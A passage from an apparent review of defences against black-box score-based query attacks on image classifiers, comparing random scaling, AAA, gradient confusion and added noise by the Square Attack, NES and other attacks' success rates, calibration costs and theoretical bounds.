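where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and sd is the standard deviation over the classes. The random factor multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so it cancels. The ratio is negative exactly when the margin is, so the attacker still knows when to stop. Their experiments don't include this attack. It would be less effective against a service that returned only rounded probabilities, because large factors push these to 0 or 1.

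The defence worsens calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The average calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and 4.5% with the wide one. The attack results also vary between experiments. For the same network and range, the Square Attack's success rate is 59.9% in one table and 69.3% in another. The second test used 10,000 images instead of 1,000, but chance in the choice of images can hardly explain a gap that large. The small lead over AAA on this network, 43.1% against 45.8%, is therefore weak evidence of a real advantage.

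### Misleading slopes

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's gradients to defend it. For each query, the defender computes how the scores depend on the pixels, then looks for probabilities close to the network's own whose loss would have a gradient in a different direction from that of the true loss. If the change alters the predicted class, a final step restores the original class.

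Their theorem supplies the missing lower bound for random noise. For very small steps in random directions, the attacker makes the wrong decision with a probability equal to the angle between the true and visible gradients, divided by 180 degrees. Javeri and colleagues measured average angles between 24 and 84 degrees on ten ImageNet images, many near 50, which corresponds to 28% wrong decisions. The bound weakens as steps get longer and the loss more curved. For a step as long as a 50-pixel square, it guarantees anything only if the gradient changes by less than about 0.2% over the step, which is hardly realistic for a neural network.

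The defence works better in experiments than the theory would suggest. With 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, it cut the Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% under AAA and 47.3% under random scaling. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues then tested attackers who average ten readings or reverse direction. Against their own defence, gradient confusion, averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images and reversing on 30.1%, while the ordinary attack did best, at 33.8%. Against AAA, the reversing attack did best, at 40.5%. But neither variant was designed for gradient confusion. Averaging is pointless against a defence that always gives the same answer, and the reversing attack targets AAA.

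Accuracy didn't change, but each query took about 15% longer. The defence also distorted the probabilities more than random scaling or AAA did. The absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The average of 0.58 is above the limit of 0.5 set in the optimisation, probably because the method rescales and corrects the probabilities afterwards.

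DLD, random scaling and gradient confusion all leave the predicted class unchanged, so they don't remove any adversarial examples. They make these examples harder for a score-based attack to find, but they don't affect an attack that uses only the predicted class.

### Random search or gradient estimation

The published tests disagree about which kind of attack is easier to disrupt. Both Qin and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues added noise of 0.02 to images for a ResNet-50, with the same budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The success rates were:

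| Attack | Method | 2021 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Gradient estimation | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| ZO-signSGD | Gradient estimation | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Bandits | Gradient estimation | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| SignHunter | Search | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| Square Attack | Search | 89.9% | 75.5% |

The hardest attack to stop was the Square Attack in 2021 but NES in 2026, probably because the 2021 attackers chose the best step size and number of readings for each attack, while the 2026 test used fixed settings. Averaging helped both search methods in the 2021 tests, where both did about 15 points better than in 2026.

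The effect of the noise also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget of 5, the same noise reduced the Square Attack's success rate from 98.5% to 27.8% in the 2026 test, but ZO-signSGD's only from 96.7% to 91.5%. Without a defence, the L2 Square Attack needed 1,264 queries on average, against 74 for the L-infinity version, so the noise has far more chances to leave a false record. An attack's vulnerability to noise may depend more on how many correct decisions it needs in a row than on whether it estimates a gradient.

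### Deployed classifiers

None of these defence papers tests the Square Attack on a commercial image classifier. The researchers ran the networks themselves and gave the attack every score at full precision, so there is little evidence about deployed systems. A real service might round its scores, which would hide small improvements, or return only the top few classes. It might also compare each query with earlier ones to detect a long series of nearly identical images, although Qin and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of storage and computation. The nearest evidence is in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), where Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran the accept-or-reject loop on images using a model's own comparison of two inputs instead of scores.
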